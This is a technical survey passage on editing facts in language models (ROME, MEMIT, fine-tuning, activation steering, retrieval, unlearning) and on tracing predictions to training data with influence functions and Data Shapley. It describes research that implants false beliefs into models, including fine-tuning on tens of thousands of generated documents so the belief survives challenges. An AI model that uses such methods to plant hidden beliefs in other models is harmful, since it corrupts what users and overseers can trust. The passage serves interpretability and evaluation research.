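In a neural network, a fact such as the location of a building depends on many weights, and each of those weights also affects other outputs. There is therefore no asthma term that a doctor could find on a plot and set to zero. Anyone with access to the weights can change them, but it is hard to change one behaviour without affecting others. Most of the research concerns facts in language models, because it is easy to check whether an edit has changed the model's answer.

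### Three tests of an edit

Suppose a developer wants a language model to say that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, is in Paris. Researchers often use false facts like this one because a model that gives the new answer almost certainly got it from the edit. A good edit changes the target behaviour, carries over to related inputs and leaves the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs unchanged.

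| Test | Question | Before | After a good edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | What city is the Space Needle in? | Seattle | Paris |
| Related: new wording | Where would I go to visit the Space Needle? | Seattle | Paris |
| Related: consequence | What country is the Space Needle in? | United States | France |
| Related: consequence | What currency would I need for a ticket? | Dollars | Euros |
| Unrelated: same subject | What kind of structure is the Space Needle? | A tower | A tower |
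| Unrelated: similar subject | What city is Pike Place Market in? | Seattle | Seattle |

Most papers call the three tests reliability, generalisation and locality. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have traditionally tested generalisation only on paraphrases. A model could therefore score perfectly on all three tests and still place the Space Needle in the United States. Some newer benchmarks score the consequences of an edit separately, as portability.

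*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) sets out which other facts should change after an edit and which should not. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also name Prince as Nicholas's sibling, and name Nicholas when asked for a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" or of the founder of Paisley Park Records. It should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling and give the same answer for his mother. Cohen and colleagues tested three popular editing methods on a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. The methods usually changed the edited fact but did poorly on most of the other checks. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best.

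The consequences an edit should have are not always clear. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, would a year on Earth have a different length? Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise this question in *Believe It or Not* and address it by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the new fact is true. An assessor should likewise decide before the edit which answers should change.

### Fine-tuning on corrections

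Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, for example, the developer gives it "The Space Needle is in the city of", calculates the loss −log p(Paris), and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it. This requires access to the weights and a list of desired answers, but no understanding of how the model works.

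A model trained on that one sentence may learn to output "Paris" only after those exact words, or after any question about a location. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, added paraphrases of the new fact to the training data to prevent the first problem, and unedited facts to prevent the second. They also trained the model to predict only the answer, not the words of the question. With these changes, fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editing methods on two standard benchmarks.

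### Rank-one editing

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, starts from a hypothesis about where a network stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the hypothesis with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on.
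2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the city wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last word of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layers' MLPs, the parts that process each word separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that an MLP in the middle layers receives a code for the subject and returns facts about it.

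They therefore treat one of the MLP's weight matrices, *W*, as a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject, the key *k*, goes in, and the value *v* = *Wk* comes out. To edit a fact, ROME first finds the key *k*\* for "Space Needle" by averaging over many short texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes *W* so that *k*\* returns *v*\* and the other stored pairs change as little as possible. If *K* holds the existing keys and *V* their values, the last step is a constrained least-squares problem:

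minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix *C* = KKᵀ measures how large the existing keys' components are along each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The change is rank-one, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

A small example shows what *C* does. Suppose a layer's keys have two numbers, its values have one, and *W* = (1, 1). The layer stores four facts with the key (1, 0) and one with the key (0, 1), all with the value 1. The new subject's key is (1, 1). The layer currently returns 2 for this key, and the developer wants it to return 7.

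| Update | New *W* | Output for the new subject | Change to each of the four facts | Change to the fifth fact | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without *C* | (3.5, 3.5) | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 31.25 |
| ROME | (2, 5) | 7 | 1 | 4 | 20 |

ROME puts most of the change in the direction that fewer facts use. This reduces the total damage, but the fifth fact changes more than it would have without *C*. The calculation also contains nothing about countries or currencies, so answers about them change only if later layers happen to process the new value correctly.

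ROME requires access to the weights and activations. Its designers relied on a partial understanding of the network, but a user only has to supply a prompt, a subject and a new answer. In 10,000 separate edits of GPT-2 XL, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Many facts at once

ROME breaks down when a developer applies it repeatedly. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, only 21.0% of the new answers were right. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, reported these figures and introduced MEMIT, which calculates all the edits together. It minimises the squared errors on old and new facts combined, without requiring any new fact to be exact:

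Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the weights, K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, and *R* is the difference between the values the developer wants and the current ones. C₀ is *C* multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old facts. In the tiny layer, with C₀ equal to *C*, the new subject's output would rise from 2 to about 4.8 instead of 7, because a larger increase would harm the old facts more than it would help the new one.

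MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in the case of GPT-J. The first closes a sixth of the gap, the second closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. After 10,000 edits, the model gave 96.7% of the new answers, or 89.7% when the question was paraphrased. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%. AlphaEdit, a later method in the same family, restricts the update to directions that should leave the outputs for a sample of preserved facts unchanged.

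### Correcting concepts and steering activations

The concept-based models described earlier, usually called concept bottleneck models, let people intervene on values that are easier to understand. Suppose the lender uses a network that reads bank statements, estimates an applicant's income and number of missed payments, and puts only these two numbers into the loan formula. It estimates an income of 40 and 2 missed payments, so the score is −1.0. A loan officer notices that the network counted two bank fees as missed payments. She changes the 2 to 0, which raises the score to 0.6, and the applicant gets the loan.

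The officer has to understand what the concept means and know its correct value, but not how the network estimated it. Her correction applies to only one applicant, so the network will misread the next statement with such fees in the same way. To fix the error permanently, the lender has to retrain the part of the network that reads statements. The lender can also edit the formula, as with any simple model. A correction can mislead if the concept's label is inaccurate, or if the network used the same fees to estimate another concept, which keeps its old value.

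Most networks have no named concepts, but developers can look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to one. To make a model more formal, for example, they average its activations over formal texts, do the same for informal texts, and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction *d*. While the model runs, they replace the activations *h* of one layer with

h′ = h + αd

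A positive α should make the text more formal and a negative α less formal. Developers can also remove the component of *h* along *d*. This technique, called activation steering, works only while it is switched on, but developers can make the shift along *d* permanent by adding αd to the layer's constant terms.

Steering requires access to the activations and two sets of examples, but little understanding of the model. The direction captures every average difference between the two sets, so if the formal texts are also about law, steering may add legal vocabulary. Steering also affects every input, so it suits general tendencies better than single facts. A large α can push the activations out of distribution. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than methods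 based on interpretability. The developers of Steerling-8B instead trained named variables into the model, so users do not have to search for directions.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in changing it. They used causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly to measure how strongly each layer contributed to each fact, then edited the fact at nine layers with ROME. If location mattered, edits should have worked best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects.

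Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet the edits still worked.

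One reason may be that little variation was left to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly its failure there. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and measures of success. When they designed a version of the task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing did predict success to some extent, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better.

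Later work supports the result. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on 1,000 facts, separately at each of 160 locations. Almost every location gave near-perfect success on the target questions. Location mattered more on the other tests, where early layers did best on paraphrases and late layers better preserved the model's general abilities. The researchers found this by trying the locations, not by tracing facts. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) compared layers chosen by analysing gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes, with layers chosen by causal mediation analysis, the family of methods that includes causal tracing. After ten edits, the layers chosen by gradients scored 7.9% better on average.

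These results weaken the case for editability as a sign of interpretability. In an additive model, the plot that shows an editor which term to change also shows what the change will do, but in a neural network an edit can succeed at a location unrelated to where the fact appears to be stored. An assessor who treats editability as evidence of understanding should therefore ask the developer to predict an edit's effects before making it. A developer who can correct the model's answer about which city the Space Needle is in, but can't predict how the edit will affect its answer about the country, doesn't understand the model much.

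Understanding a model can still help with editing it. Orgad and colleagues count ROME and its successors among the successes of interpretability research, because the idea of an MLP as a lookup table led to a working method. Hase and colleagues' result counts against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, but it does not show that treating the MLP as a lookup table was a bad idea.

### Edits under realistic conditions

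Editing methods usually scored around 96% in published tests, but those tests helped the models in ways that no user could. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a benchmark, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three popular question-answering datasets. They edited the correct answers into models that had got the questions wrong, then compared the usual test with a realistic one:

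| | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The same question as in the edit | The question with task instructions |
| Writing the answer | The test supplies the correct earlier words | The model continues from its own words |
| End of the answer | At the length of the correct answer | Where the model stops |
| Marking | Share of matching words | Another language model marks it right or wrong |

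Teacher forcing, which means supplying the correct earlier words before the model predicts each next one, hides mistakes. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the edited model would write "Wilhelm Wien". The usual test marks the second word wrong, then supplies "Conrad" before the model predicts the third. If the model then predicts "Röntgen", it scores two out of three, even though it would have named the wrong physicist on its own.

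Tests that cut off the model's answer hide even more failures. When Llama-3-8B received plain questions and continued from its own output, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% with the answer cut off to 47.8% when the model had to end the answer itself. The rate for fine-tuning fell from 100% to 20.2%. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false.

The next table shows the share of correct answers for Llama-2-7b-chat. The last column comes from a separate run in which Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory.

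| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |

After 1,000 edits, fine-tuning averaged 40.5% across three models, while the other methods averaged about 3%. GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged but rarely produced the new answers.

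An edited model can also write the new answer but fail to choose it from a list of options. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it multiple-choice questions that offered both the old and new answers. After edits with the RLEdit method, the model wrote the new answer 72.5% of the time but chose it only 41.9% of the time, up from 33.7% before any edit. After edits with AlphaEdit, it wrote the new answer 78.0% of the time and chose it 79.4% of the time, so the gap depends on the method. Gu and colleagues conclude that many edits leave the model's underlying memory in place. A more cautious reading is that these edits fail to generalise to another question format, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on them.

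### Long sequences of edits

Each edit in a sequence can damage both earlier edits and unrelated facts. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) points out that changes too small to notice after one edit can add up over many.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. A model's activations vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts them by *c* in a direction where they normally vary by *s*, the relative size of the shift is *c*/*s*. A shift of 0.01 is therefore 1% of the normal variation if that variation is 1, but ten times the normal variation if it is 0.001. Larger relative shifts were associated with worse results for ROME and, on most measures, for MEMIT. There was no significant relationship for AlphaEdit, so relative size is at best a partial explanation.

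Much of the problem with fine-tuning was the order of training. In their later study, Yang and colleagues found that editing researchers usually trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next. They divided 1,000 facts into five groups and trained Llama-3-8B on them this way. At the end, the model answered 96% of the last group correctly but only 51% of the first. When they went through all the facts several times, as in ordinary training, the model answered at least 97% of every group correctly.

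The editing method LocFT-BF trains a small part of the network on batches of facts. After 3,000 edits, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 99.0% of the original questions and 75.8% of paraphrases, compared with 64.5% and 40.6% for AlphaEdit. The model's average on general benchmarks fell from 57.3% to 57.0%. In the largest test, which put 100,000 facts into Qwen2.5-72B, the model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the original questions and 57.6% of paraphrases. Its general score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. The models wrote these answers without teacher forcing.

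This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can change many answers. But a developer who receives corrections one at a time has to store them and retrain on all of them, which Yang and colleagues recommend and think takes little compute. The main measures also leave out the consequences of each fact, and an average over general benchmarks would not reveal that a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris now places Pike Place Market there too.

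Reversing an edit with another edit is unreliable. Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 facts into a model, replaced them with false ones, and then tried to restore the first set. With the editing method AlphaEdit, the model chose the intended answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. Keeping a copy of the original weights gives developers a more reliable way to undo an edit.

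### Whether consequences follow

Slocum and colleagues ran the most demanding tests of consequences. One of their 24 false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The last request doesn't mention cakes or temperatures, but hotter ovens should wear out sooner and need more maintenance.

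AlphaEdit did badly. The researchers split the description of each fact into many single-sentence edits, but the method often changed one consequence of the fact without the others. Stating the fact in the prompt worked well on these tasks, but the model often stopped treating the fact as true when challenged. The best method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true. The edited model usually applied the fact in all three tasks and continued to treat it as true even when told that its training had included something false.

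The edits with the best consequences came from better training data, since this method requires no understanding of the model's internal workings. However, the researchers had to mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and mark the generated documents with a tag to stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated answers. The results also leave out answers that the judge, another language model, classified as ambiguous. The method was less reliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

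### Retrieval and retraining as alternatives

Developers can keep a model's answers up to date without changing its weights. With retrieval, they store corrections as text, and the system adds the relevant ones to each prompt. Ren and colleagues compared retrieval with weight editing, using answers that the models wrote freely. The table shows results after a sequence of edits for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers. SCR is the retrieval method.

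| Method | New answers | Paraphrases | Consequences | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 45.3% | 15.5% |

Every method scored low on unrelated questions, as did the unedited model, which got only 15.5%. AlphaEdit lost about half of that score, and retrieval lost none of it. Weight edits can also fail when the model reasons, because it can start with the new answer and then return to the old fact.

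Retrieval makes the prompts longer, so each answer takes more time. Even with retrieval, the model missed more than half of the consequences. The comparison also doesn't show whether retrieval beats good fine-tuning, because Ren and colleagues included an older version of fine-tuning, FT-L, which hardly worked in Yang and colleagues' experiments even with the better order of training.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with real updates in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They collected 506,035 questions and answers from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. Both retrieval and continued fine-tuning could outperform the specialised editing methods at this scale. For facts that change often, retrieval is probably the better default, since anyone can read the list of corrections and delete one. But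 retrieval corrects the system's answers without changing the model, which will still give the old answer when someone runs it without the list.

### Removing knowledge

Developers sometimes want a model to lose information, such as private data or instructions for something dangerous. They can attempt this, which is called unlearning, with most of the methods above, for instance by fine-tuning the model to stop giving an answer or by removing a direction from its activations. The three tests still apply, so the model should fail to provide the information, fail when the request is reworded, and keep related knowledge.

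The first two are hard to verify because a model that fails to answer may have lost the information, or may have learned not to give it in reply to questions like those in the test. In Slocum and colleagues' gravity example, the model used the false law in one setting and recognised it as false in another. A test of only physics problems would have suggested that the true law was gone.

Ideally, assessors would compare the edited model with one trained from the start without the information, but training a second large model is usually too expensive. They can instead try to recover the information with new wordings, other languages, hints, multiple-choice questions and a little further training. If any attempt succeeds, the removal failed, but if they all fail, other methods may still recover the information. Developers should therefore report which attempts they made and how much effort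 they put into them, and should not claim that the information is gone.

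## Tracing a prediction to training examples in small models

The lender's loan formula is quick to read, but its weights of 0.04 and −0.8 came from all the past loans together, and the formula doesn't show which borrowers mattered most. A model can therefore be simple in its features but still hard to trace to its data. The usual measure of an example's contribution is its leave-one-out effect, the change in a prediction when someone removes the example and refits the model.

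### Neighbours, leaves and lines

With nearest neighbours, an assessor can list the examples behind a prediction directly. The lender decides from the five past borrowers most similar to the applicant, so the assessor lists those five records. Their leave-one-out effects are less obvious, because the sixth-closest borrower replaces whichever one is deleted. If four of the five repaid, no single deletion can change the decision. If three repaid, deleting one of those three leads to a refusal only if the sixth borrower defaulted.

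A decision tree's predictions can be traced less completely. The lender's small tree refuses our applicant because she is in the leaf for people with 2 or more missed payments and an income below 60. An assessor can list the past borrowers in that leaf, whose outcomes determined its prediction. But the threshold of 60 was set in training by comparing those borrowers with higher earners, and the first question was selected by comparing all the borrowers. Removing borrowers from another leaf could move the threshold to 40, and she would then get the loan.

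*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts only the training examples in the leaf as support for a tree's prediction. It avoids the problem of moving thresholds by fixing the leaves in advance, using one tree trained on all the data. This makes the calculation easier but leaves out the examples that shaped the splits.

Least squares computes every coefficient of a linear model from all the training examples, so even a borrower quite unlike the applicant can affect her score. This means there is no smaller group of examples to list for a prediction, as there is with a tree's leaf or a nearest-neighbour model's neighbourhood.

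### Removing one example from a linear regression

Suppose the training data are five examples with one feature, *x* = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, and targets *y* = −2, −1, 0, 1, 7. The first four lie on the line *y* = *x*, and the last is far above it. Least squares fits the line 1 + 2*x*, which predicts 5 at *x* = 2. Without the last example, it fits *y* = *x* exactly and predicts 2, so the example's leave-one-out effect on this prediction is −3.

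Finding every leave-one-out effect this way takes *n* + 1 fits for *n* examples, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. For linear regression, a formula known since the 1970s gives all of them from a single fit. It relies on the fact that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets:

ŷ_i = Σ_j w_ij × y_j

The weights w_ij depend only on the features. Here they equal 0.2 + x_i × x_j / 10, so raising the last target by 1 would raise the prediction at *x* = 2 by 0.6. An example's weight in its own prediction is called its leverage, h_j. Examples with unusual features have high leverage. An example's residual, r_j, is its target minus the model's prediction. For the last example, the residual is 7 − 5 = 2.

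The formula follows in four steps:

1. Fit the line without example *j*, and let *d* be the amount by which y_j exceeds its prediction.
2. Put the example back with its target lowered by *d*, so that it lies exactly on this line. Refitting changes nothing, because the line already fits the other examples as well as possible and has no error on this one.
3. The line without example *j* is therefore the same as the full fit with y_j lowered by *d*. Lowering that target reduces prediction *i* by w_ij × *d*, and the example's own prediction by h_j × *d*.
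4. The example's own prediction was y_j − r_j and is now y_j − *d*, a fall of *d* − r_j. Setting this equal to h_j × *d* gives *d* = r_j / (1 − h_j).

The leave-one-out effect on prediction *i* is therefore

change = −w_ij × r_j / (1 − h_j)

For the last example this is −0.6 × 2 / 0.4 = −3, which matches the result of refitting. The table shows how removing each example changes the prediction at *x* = 2, along with an estimate that leaves out the division by 1 − h_j.

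| Example (*x*, *y*) | Residual | Leverage | Weight in the prediction at *x* = 2 | Exact change | Estimate without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.50 | +0.2 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.25 | +0.2 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +1.14 | +0.8 |
| (2, 7) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −3.00 | −1.2 |

High leverage alone doesn't make an example influential. The examples at both ends each have a leverage of 0.6, but removing the left one changes the prediction by only 0.5, because the line passes closer to it and it has less weight at *x* = 2. Removing an example that lies exactly on the line doesn't change the prediction, whatever the example's leverage.

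### The influence function

The last column of the table contains the estimates of the influence function, a formula that also works for models without an exact shortcut. To derive it for the regression, keep the example in the data but lower its weight in the sum of squared errors from 1 to 1 − *t*. The same argument as before, with the target lowered by *t* × *d*, gives

change = −t × w_ij × r_j / (1 − t × h_j)

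When *t* is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the change is about −t × w_ij × r_j. The influence function extrapolates this initial rate of change to *t* = 1. For the last example, it gives an estimate of −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, but the true change is −3.

The estimate is too small because the line moves away from the example as the example loses weight. The example's residual then grows, so each further reduction in weight changes the prediction more. Halving the last example's weight lowers the prediction by 0.86, and removing the other half lowers it by another 2.14.

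Omitting the division can also change the ranking of examples. In the table, (−2, −2) and (0, 0) have the same estimate, although removing the first has twice the effect. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the influence function can misidentify the most influential example even in linear regression.

For other models, let θ be the parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on training example *z*. At the fitted parameters θ̂, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Lowering the weight of *z* by a small ε leaves a gradient of −ε∇L(z, θ̂), and the parameters have to move by some Δ to bring it back to zero. A small move changes the gradient by HΔ, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. So HΔ = ε∇L(z, θ̂), and Δ = εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Removing the example means setting ε to 1/*n*, which gives for any output *f* of the model

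estimated change in f = (1/n) × ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient of the loss measures how hard the example pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a movement, which is larger in directions where the other examples offer little resistance. The formula needs four assumptions:

- The loss has second derivatives.
- The average loss is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum and *H* has an inverse.
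- Training has reached that minimum.
- Removing one example is a small change.

The regression meets the first three assumptions exactly, so the whole error of 1.8 comes from the last one. That assumption is safer in larger datasets. Leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of coefficients, so with 10,000 loans and three coefficients the average leverage is 0.0003. Dividing by one minus that, or 0.9997, makes no practical difference. A very unusual borrower could still have a much higher leverage.

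In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) restore the division that ordinary influence functions omit, using a version of leverage that also works for logistic regression. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from five image, text and audio datasets and refitted the models. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removal, while the rescaled ones were close to the results of refitting. The two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered parameters, or when training strongly penalised large weights. The correction adds almost no computation for such models, so there is little reason to omit it.

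Neither version shows the effect of correcting an example instead of deleting it. If the last target should have been 4, correcting it would lower the prediction at *x* = 2 by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, extended weights like this 0.6 to small neural networks and tested them on Californian house prices, which are capped in the data at about $500,000. They used the weights to predict how the network's predictions would change if the capped values were 20% higher, then refitted the network to check. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the weights scored 0.99 and the influence function 0.24. An assessor who suspects a recording error should therefore calculate the effect of correcting the example, not of deleting it.

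### Koh and Liang's experiments

Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s. Few machine-learning researchers used them until *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to calculate them without forming the whole Hessian. Koh and Liang first tested the estimates on a logistic regression fitted to 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For one test image that the model misclassified, they found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, then retrained the model without each one in turn. The estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely, as one would expect with seven times as many training examples as parameters.

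In another experiment, Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter. They ranked the emails by how much the loss on each one would rise if it were missing from the training data, then simulated a person checking and correcting the labels in that order. This order repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the emails that had the highest training loss or checking at random.

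Koh and Liang traced an error in a simple model, a logistic regression, to four training examples. They started with hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, in which three of the 24 children under 10 had returned to hospital soon after leaving. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, which left three returns among four children, and the model trained on the remaining records misclassified many children in the test set. Reading every weight did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for one of the misclassified children, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example.

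Koh and Liang also tried models that break the formula's assumptions. For a support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner, the formula greatly overestimated the effects. When they smoothed the corner for the calculation only, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

The researchers then trained a small neural network with 2,616 parameters and stopped before it had converged. Its loss was not convex, so they had to add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, a correction called damping, for the calculation to work. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86. This result was encouraging, but it is weak evidence about larger networks. After removing each image, the researchers continued training from the existing weights, so the test did not show what a network trained from scratch without that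 image would have done.

### Why single effects do not add up

Removing one example can have little effect when a similar one remains. Suppose the data contain the example (2, 7) twice. The prediction at *x* = 2 is now 5.75, and each copy has a leverage of 0.375 and a residual of 1.25.

| Removed | Exact change | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | −0.75 | −0.47 |
| Both copies | −3.75 | −0.94 |

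The two single effects add up to −1.5, but removing both copies changes the prediction by −3.75. Hu and colleagues give the general rule that removing all *c* identical copies, each with leverage *h*, has c(1 − h) / (1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. Here that factor is 5. With ten copies, removing one would lower the prediction by only 0.03, while removing all ten would lower it by 4.69. Someone who saw only the single effects could therefore conclude that none of the ten mattered.

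The effect of removing one example can also depend on whether a quite different example is present. In the original five-example data, removing (1, 1) raises the prediction by 1.14 and removing (2, 7) lowers it by 3. These effects sum to −1.86, but removing both examples lowers the prediction by 3. This is because the four examples left after removing (2, 7) all lie on one line, so removing one of them doesn't change the prediction.

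The influence function cannot capture any of this, because its estimate for a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a sum can also hide large opposing effects. The five estimates in the first table add up to zero, although one of them is −1.2.

The sums are more useful on real data than these examples suggest. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of similar examples from five datasets and refitted logistic regressions. Each group made up between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The estimates usually understated the size of the effects but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The researchers could not fully explain this, and they constructed artificial data in which the estimate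 had the wrong sign. Influence functions are therefore a reasonable way to choose which groups to examine. To find out how much one branch's loans affected a decision, the lender should remove all of them and refit the model.

Finding the most influential group is harder when nobody knows its members beforehand. One approach is to remove the most influential example, refit the model, recalculate all the effects and repeat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, this found groups with more influence than the top examples from a single list. It can still miss a set of duplicates, because none of the copies looks important at the start.

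### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed Data Shapley, which takes such overlaps into account when dividing credit among examples. It applies the idea behind Shapley values for features to training examples. The method adds the examples to the training data in every possible order, retrains the model at each step, and gives each example the average change it makes. This is usually the change in the model's accuracy on test data, but it can also be the change in a single prediction. The values follow from three conditions: an example that never changes the result gets zero, two examples that always contribute equally get the same value, and values for separate results add up.

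The duplicates show how this differs from leave-one-out. For simplicity, suppose the four examples on the line are always in the data and we add only the two copies of (2, 7), one at a time. The prediction at *x* = 2 starts at 2, rises to 5 with one copy and reaches 5.75 with both. Whichever copy comes first adds 3 and the other adds 0.75, so each has a value of 1.875, the average of the two. These values sum to the full rise of 3.75, while the leave-one-out effects sum to only 1.5.

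In tests on three datasets with some wrong labels, Ghorbani and Zou found the errors sooner when they checked the examples with the lowest values first than when they ranked examples by leave-one-out effect. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for a logistic regression but was little better than random checking for the other two models, one of which was a small neural network.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Calculating exact values can require training a model on every subset of the data, which means 64 models for six examples and about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the examples and stop adding examples once the model performs about as well as it does with all the data. Each order can still require training the model hundreds of times. Nearest neighbours is again an exception. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) cites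 an algorithm that efficiently calculates the exact values for this method.

A Data Shapley value also doesn't predict the effect of removing any particular set of examples. Each copy's value is 1.875, but the prediction falls by 0.75 without one copy and by 3.75 without both. The values are suited to dividing credit, such as deciding how much to pay each supplier of data. To find out what the model would have predicted without certain examples, an assessor still has to estimate the effect of removing exactly those examples or refit the model without them.

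## Tracing outputs to training data in large models

Suppose a language model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and someone wants to know which training texts are behind the sentence. An assessor could delete one borrower from the lender's data and refit the loan formula in a second. But a large language model learns from billions of documents, and retraining it even once is usually too expensive. Researchers have several other ways to trace its outputs, which are suited to different questions.

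| Question | Method | What the answer can support |
|---|---|---|
| Which training texts contain the same words? | Search the training data for exact matches | This wording was in the training data |
| Which training texts does the model represent as similar? | Compare the model's activations for the texts and the output | The model processes these texts much as it does the output |
| Which training texts changed the output? | Retrain without them, or estimate the result | Without these texts, the output would have been different |

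If the sentence appears on 500 web pages, a search can find all of them, but removing any one from the training data would probably not change the model's output. The model might also have learned the date from a list of world's fairs and their landmarks that doesn't contain the sentence.

### Texts that contain the same words

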